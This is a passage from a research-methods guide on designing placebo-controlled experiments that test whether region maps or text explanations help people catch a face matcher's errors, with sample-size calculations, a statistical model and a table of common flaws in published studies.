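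Experiments have not yet shown how much this helps with faces. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of explanations may depend on the task, and cite a mushroom-picking experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) in which explanations improved people's decisions. But the heatmaps of hotel rooms brought no reliable gain, even though they sometimes highlighted a difference. A fair test for face verification would include false matches with a visible fault, such as sunglasses, and false matches between two people who look alike. If the argument is right, the map should help officers reject the first kind but help little with the second, or lead to worse decisions.

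## Planning a complete study and judging a published one

A border agency that wants to know whether a map or text explanation helps lay users catch a face matcher's errors will have to run its own study, because the closest published experiment on face verification had only 21 participants. The agency can borrow much of the design from earlier studies.

### Six screens to compare

Everyone in the study judges pairs from the same collection, and chance decides which of six screens each person gets:

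- no help
- the matcher's decision
- the decision and a real region map
- the decision and a placebo map, which belongs to another pair
- the decision and a faithful text
- the decision and an equally fluent text that carries no information about the pair

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Decision against no help | what the bare decision does |
| Real map against decision | whether adding the map changes results, for whatever reason |
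| Real map against placebo map | whether the map's content matters |
| Placebo map against decision | whether the mere presence of a map matters |
| Faithful text against uninformative text | whether the text's content matters |
| Faithful text against real map | which of the two works better, but not why |

To decide whether to buy the maps, the agency mainly needs to compare the real map with the decision alone. The placebo matters if the map helps, since people may have done better only because a coloured picture made them look at the faces for longer.

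Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran an experiment of this kind on a related task, guessing a person's age from one photograph. Some of the 1,058 participants guessed alone, and others saw a neural network's estimate. Three more groups saw the estimate with a saliency map, which came from the same network, from a faulty network that had learned to use the background, or from a program that coloured random spots near the edge of the picture. All three groups saw estimates from the same good network, so the quality of the advice could not explain a difference between them.

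| What people saw | Average error in years | How reasonable the map seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 | |
| Estimate | 8.4 | |
| Estimate and real map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and faulty network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The four groups given an estimate did not differ reliably in accuracy. Without the estimate-only group, Chu and colleagues could have reported that real maps cut people's errors by two years, even though the estimate alone accounted for 1.6 of those years.

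### A placebo that people believe

A placebo explanation can earn as much trust as a real one, as Eiband, Buschek and Krémer showed in a study with 30 people and a program that recommends food (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019).

A clumsy placebo causes the opposite problem. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If the placebo map coloured the wall behind the traveller orange, the real map might do better only because the placebo had put people off. One of Chu's participants noticed that the network seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations".

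A believable placebo is fairly easy to make with region maps. Software can colour the nose, eyes and jaw of the faces on the screen using the scores for those regions from another pair. The other pair must have received the same decision, so that "match" never appears above a mostly purple face. But the software should choose that pair without regard to whether the decision was right. If false matches tend to produce paler maps, a placebo that always came from another false match would contain a real clue that the decision was wrong.

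A placebo map can also resemble the real one too closely. The eyes and nose dominate most comparisons, so maps from two different pairs may look nearly identical, and then both groups see practically the same thing. Researchers should measure how similar each placebo is to its real map and replace any placebo that is too similar.

For the texts, borrowing from another pair is riskier, because a borrowed text might mention a beard that neither man has. A safer placebo uses sentences that are true of every pair, such as "The system measured both faces and compared the results. It took the whole face into account." The faithful text could read, "Covering the eyes lowered the score most. Covering the mouth raised it slightly." Neither text should include an argument that the decision is correct. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations can be very persuasive, so a placebo with such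 an argument would test the effect of persuasion instead of the effect of an empty text.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included a placebo text in a study of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks but raised confidence, and the placebo results indicated that this rise came from the presence of a text, not its content. The "readers" were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the language models that had written the explanations, so the study is a good argument for including a placebo but poor evidence about officers.

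Participants' expectations can also change the results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers tried to produce a placebo effect just by changing how they described a system. A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), reports that belief in a sham AI can change people's decisions and how well they think they are doing. All six groups should therefore read the same description of the matcher, and nobody should hear that other participants get a better screen.

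### One screen per person

Each participant should see only one kind of screen. Someone who saw both real and placebo maps might notice that some fitted the faces better, and whatever she learned from the real maps would affect how she read the placebos.

Using separate groups adds noise, because people differ widely in how well they match faces. In the experiment by Carragher and colleagues, unaided accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 100%. These differences would largely cancel out if each person tried every screen. With separate groups, the study needs more people and a measure of each person's ability before the main task begins.

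A design in which every participant tries every version suits simpler changes. Kokje and colleagues showed each person some decisions with a similarity score and some without. This was reasonable because both displays were genuine, so seeing one did not expose the other as a fake.

### Who takes part

The participants should be adults with no training in computer vision or face comparison, including older people and people from several ethnic groups. They take a short face matching test before the main task. The Glasgow Face Matching Test 2 has two short forms of 40 pairs each, and *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences* reports that one form takes about five minutes. If the main task uses the Glasgow photographs, *The Oxford Face Matching Test* describes a test that could be used instead.

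Asking participants to rate their own face-matching ability would be quicker than testing it, but nearly useless. In the study by Carragher and colleagues, people's confidence in their ability did not reliably correlate with their accuracy. Researchers can use the test score to balance the groups and make the analysis more precise. They should not use it to reject weak matchers, since some officers are weak matchers too.

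Online studies also need a way to remove people who click without looking. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, added pairs of politicians who look nothing alike and removed anyone who called them the same person. They showed these pairs without a matcher decision. If they had shown "match", a participant who agreed might have been over-relying on the matcher, and the researchers would have removed data on the behaviour they wanted to study.

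Removing people for poor results in the main task carries the same risk. In one experiment, Kokje and colleagues removed statistical outliers, people who scored below chance and people who answered too fast, which left 78 of 90 participants. If a map led a few people to accept nearly every wrong decision, removing those people could hide part of the harm.

### Choosing the faces

Face pairs that are too easy leave little room for an explanation to help. In Hua and colleagues' first experiment, which used the short Glasgow test, participants did so well unaided that the effects were not statistically significant despite a large sample, though they were in the expected direction. The team then switched to harder pairs, on which unaided accuracy was 65.3%, and found the expected effect.

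A pilot study can prevent this problem. Mueller and colleagues tested their 160 pairs on 30 people, and the share who judged a pair correctly ranged from 23% to 97%. The agency needs pairs with a similar range of difficulty. Its false matches should include both lookalikes and pairs with a visible fault, such as sunglasses.

Mueller and colleagues also matched the ethnic mix of their faces to the London census: 54% white, 14% Black, 21% Asian and 11% mixed or other. But all the faces were male. The white faces belonged to Polish media personalities, while the others came from modelling agencies' websites, so any difference in results between ethnic groups could have been due to different photographers. A better set would include women and men from every group, all taken from the same source.

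The pairs that the matcher gets wrong should have the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those it gets right. Otherwise, participants might be less accurate when the matcher is wrong only because those faces are less familiar to them. The kinds of faces that are less familiar vary by participant, as *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* notes, so researchers should also record participants' ethnicity.

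### Real errors of both kinds

Researchers often simulate a matcher's errors by reversing some of its correct decisions. Hua and colleagues used a matcher that judged all 78 of their pairs correctly at a threshold of 0.40. They reversed its decisions on the pairs nearest the threshold: three mismatch pairs that scored 0.39, 0.35 and 0.28, and three match pairs that scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.47. This is sensible in a study that shows decisions without explanations, because a real matcher is most likely to fail on such pairs.

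Reversing the decision shown on screen does not work in a study of explanations. The system rejected the pair that scored 0.28, so a faithful map would show why the score was low while the screen said "match". The researchers would have to show a map that contradicts the displayed decision or alter the map, which would make it unfaithful.

The agency therefore needs real errors, which it can collect by running a matcher on a large set of labelled photographs. With a matcher that is 99.9% accurate, finding 24 errors takes about 24,000 pairs. With FaceNet, which made 14 errors on 198 pairs in Kokje and colleagues' study, it takes about 340. Using the weaker matcher saves work, but a modern system might never make some of its mistakes. The team should also check beforehand that the maps for these 24 pairs are faithful.

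Half the matcher's errors in the study should be false matches and half false non-matches. A participant who just agrees with the matcher gets both kinds wrong, while one who leans towards "match" accepts the false matches but corrects the false non-matches. If the study included only false matches, the two habits would look the same.

Each participant judges 60 pairs, and the matcher is wrong on six of them, with three errors of each kind. Four sets of 60 pairs use up the 24 errors. Participants learn, truthfully, that the matcher is right on 90% of the pairs in the test. A good passport matcher is far more accurate, but with a matcher that is right 99.9% of the time, a participant would have to judge 6,000 pairs to see six errors.

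### How many pairs should be mismatches

Impostors are rare at a real border, which is a reason to make mismatches rare in the study. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half the pairs were.

In a set of 60 pairs, however, a tenth is only six mismatches. If three of those are false matches, the matcher catches only half of the impostors, which no agency would accept. With three false matches among 30 mismatches, it catches 90%. The agency should therefore use equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, and tell participants so.

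Impostors are rarer at a border desk than in this study, so its accuracy figures will not apply directly there. Recalculating the figures for the lower rate would help only partly, because people answer differently when mismatches are rare. If a map does well, it needs a second test with few mismatches and many more pairs.

### Instructions, pay and debriefing

Participants first read what the matcher does. Those who will see a map also learn what the colours mean and answer a question to check that they have understood. The placebo group gets the same lesson. Participants then practise on three pairs, as in the study by Carragher and colleagues, which showed two correct decisions and one error and told people which was which. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that practice without errors made people rely more on the matcher, so leaving out the error would be a mistake.

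The photographs stay on the screen until the participant answers. Hua and colleagues removed them after two, five or ten seconds and only then showed the matcher's decision, which suited a study of time pressure. Removing the photographs would make a map pointless, because participants could not go back and check the features it highlights, such as the nose.

Mueller and colleagues paid participants £4.50 for a session of about half an hour, which would also be a reasonable length for this study. Chu and colleagues doubled the pay of their top performers, but here a bonus for overall accuracy would mostly reward agreeing with the matcher. The agency could instead draw one pair that the matcher got right and one that it got wrong, and pay 50 pence for each correct answer. Knowing this rule in advance might make participants more suspicious than an officer with a queue would be, but the rule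 would be the same in every group.

The researchers deceive the placebo groups, so they need an ethics committee's approval beforehand and owe these participants an explanation afterwards. After the last pair, and before revealing the deception, they ask whether anything about the map or text seemed odd, to find out how many people realised it was a placebo. They then tell participants that the map or text had nothing to do with the pairs shown, explain why they used it, and offer to delete each person's data.

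### One main result, chosen in advance

The main outcome is the share of correct answers on the six pairs that the matcher gets wrong, and the main comparison is the real map against the decision alone. The agency should register both publicly before it collects any data. Six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the 15 tests were independent, at least one would be "significant" 54% of the time. Overlapping comparisons are not independent, so the actual figure would differ, but false positives would still be a problem.

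The next outcome is users' accuracy on the pairs that the matcher gets right, because a screen that made users reject every decision would score 100% on the main outcome.

Participants answer each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", which records both their decision and their confidence. In a study by Hua and colleagues, participants answered once before they saw the matcher's decision and once after. On the pairs that the matcher got wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time when they had first been guessing, but only 6.7% of the time when their first answer had been "definitely". An explanation that moves people from "guess" to "definitely" can therefore matter even if it doesn't change their decision.

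### How many people, and how many faces

Suppose people who see only the decision get 65% of the wrong-matcher pairs right, and the agency wants to notice if a map lowers this to 55%. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed in each group:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.55, the answer is 7.85 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373.

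Six answers from one person are not independent. If they correlate at 0.2, the correction used earlier for the biased-model study gives 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, which doubles the number of answers needed to about 746 per group, or 125 people. The 0.2 is a cautious guess. The figures that Kokje and colleagues published imply a correlation of no more than about 0.14 across all pairs, but answers to the matcher's wrong decisions may be more alike, because a person who tends to follow the matcher does so repeatedly.

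Chu and colleagues seem not to have adjusted for the correlation between guesses from the same person. They calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group and collected about 827, roughly ten from each person, which they said gave them 93% power. If that correlation were only 0.1, the 827 guesses would be equivalent to about 436 independent ones, fewer than the 546 they needed. Their finding that maps made no difference is therefore less secure than 93% power would make it.

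Face pairs also vary in difficulty, often by more than people vary in ability. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, a typical person judged a typical pair correctly 92% of the time without help. Accuracy falls to about 87% for a person one standard deviation weaker than average, and to about 78% for a pair one standard deviation harder than average.

Because all six groups judge the same pairs, a hard pair lowers everyone's score and does not favour any screen. But the map's effect may also differ from pair to pair, and the groups can't cancel that out. If it varies around the average fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the uncertainty in the result has two parts:

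variance of the difference = 2 × 0.475 / (answers per group) + 0.10² / (number of pairs)

To reach 80% power, this total must not exceed (0.10 / 2.80)², or about 0.0013:

| Different pairs with a wrong decision | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 6 | no number is enough |
| 12 | 360 |
| 24 | 185 |
| 48 | 149 |

With six pairs, the agency could test every adult in the country and still not reach 80% power.

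With 24 pairs, a study with six groups of 185 needs 1,110 people. Paying them at the rate Mueller and colleagues used would cost about £5,000, before bonuses and fees. An agency that can't afford this should drop some groups instead of shrinking all of them. Keeping only the decision, real-map and placebo-map groups would take 555 people and still be enough to answer the main question.

### The statistical model

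A mixed-effects logistic model suits these data. "Logistic" means that it predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, and "mixed-effects" means that it treats the people and the pairs as samples from larger populations:

log-odds of a correct answer = group + matcher wrong + (group × matcher wrong) + test score + person + pair

The person and pair terms allow for some people being better than others and some pairs being harder. The model should also let the effect of a wrong decision vary between people, and the effect of each explanation vary between pairs. A model that doesn't let the explanation's effect vary between pairs assumes that the map works equally well on every face, so a result that depends on a few pairs where the map happened to help can look like a general one.

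The product term in brackets is an interaction, which shows whether an explanation changes accuracy differently when the matcher is right and when it is wrong. A significant interaction does not by itself show that the explanation helps. If a map makes people agree with every decision the matcher makes, accuracy goes up on correct decisions and down on wrong ones, which produces a large interaction. A map that helps people see who is in the photographs raises accuracy on both, and the interaction may be close to zero.

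### Reading an invented result

With 185 people per group and 24 wrong-matcher pairs, the study might turn out like this:

| Screen | Matcher right | Matcher wrong | All 60 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 78% | 72% | 77.4% |
| Decision | 88% | 65% | 85.7% |
| Decision and real map | 91% | 55% | 87.4% |
| Decision and placebo map | 91% | 56% | 87.5% |
| Decision and faithful text | 90% | 63% | 87.3% |
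| Decision and uninformative text | 90% | 57% | 86.7% |

The map raised overall accuracy from 85.7% to 87.4%, but on the main outcome, accuracy when the matcher was wrong, it caused a fall of 10 points. Reporting only the overall gain would be careless. Under the assumptions used to plan the study, the true fall probably lies between 3 and 17 points. The map raised the odds of a correct answer by 38% when the matcher was right and lowered them by 34% when it was wrong. The interaction is the ratio of these two odds ratios, 0.66 / 1.38, or about 0.48.

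The placebo map had almost the same effect, so the most likely explanation is that people agree more when they see any map. The study does not rule out an effect of the map's content, because it could have missed a difference of 6 or 7 points in either direction.

Readers of the faithful text caught 6 points more of the system's wrong decisions than readers of the uninformative text, but the plausible range runs from about −1 to 13. Even if the gain is real, they caught no more errors than people who saw only the decision. The faithful text's content may have offset some of the harm of showing any text, but that gives little reason to buy the explanations.

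The agency might still want the map. If these rates held for a matcher that is 99.9% accurate, then in 10,000 pairs the map would stop officers from wrongly overruling the matcher about 300 times and let through one more of its errors. But this benefit would come from officers agreeing with the matcher more often, and the placebo produced just as much agreement. An instruction to overrule the matcher less often might do the same, without suggesting to officers that they know why it reached its decision.

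### Weighing what others have published

Most published studies lack some of these parts, and they can still support a narrower claim than the one in their title.

Papers that introduce a new kind of explanation often use hand-picked examples. Three sensible maps show that the method can produce sensible maps, but not how often it does. Examples are better at proving that a fault exists. The invented facial details that Sony and colleagues found show that GPT-4o sometimes makes things up, even without a count of how often.

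Trust and preference ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In two online experiments and one in-person study, Gajos, Glassman and their co-authors at Harvard tested whether such ratings, or success at predicting an AI's output, indicate how well people decide with its help. They found that success at predicting the output did not indicate how well people decided.

A study that reports no effect should also report the range of effects its data allow. Hua and colleagues found no reliable sign that time pressure makes people accept more of a matcher's errors. Yet accuracy on those errors fell by 44% under high pressure and 31% under low pressure, and each condition contained only two errors, so they rightly leave the question open. Lukassen and colleagues defined in advance what would count as practically no effect, which was a change in the odds of between −16% and +20%, and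 required 95% of the plausible values to lie inside that range. When they compared the full set of information, including the explanation, with the forecast alone, only 35% of the values did. They therefore found no benefit on that task but did not rule one out.

Lay samples are a fair first guide to ordinary passport staff, because the officers tested by White and colleagues differed little from the public. They are a worse guide to forensic examiners or to the super-recognizers in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. Online volunteers also lack an officer's years of watching one matcher succeed and fail, and nobody knows how this experience changes the way an officer reads the matcher's explanations.

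| Fault | How it shows in the paper | What claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong-matcher trials | The matcher is right on every pair | People can use correct advice; nothing follows about catching errors |
| Only overall accuracy | One figure covers right and wrong decisions together | The total rose or fell with this matcher, on this mix of pairs |
| No decision-only group | The explanation competes only with no help | Decision and explanation together beat no help |
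| No placebo | The real explanation beats the bare decision, but no uninformative version appears | The fuller screen works better, for unknown reasons |
| Staged errors with real maps | The researchers reversed decisions but kept the original explanations | People respond in this way when the map and the decision conflict |
| Hand-picked examples | A few striking maps or texts, with no count and no rule for choosing them | The method can produce such output |
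| Trust reported as benefit | The main result is a rating of trust, clarity or satisfaction | People liked or trusted the system more |
| Null result from a small sample | "No effect" rests on a p-value above .05, with no range | The study did not detect an effect; a useful or harmful one may exist |
| Too few faces | Hundreds of participants but only a handful of wrong decisions | The result holds for those pairs |
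| Lay sample standing in for trained staff | Students or online volunteers, with conclusions about officers or examiners | The result holds for novices with little at stake |
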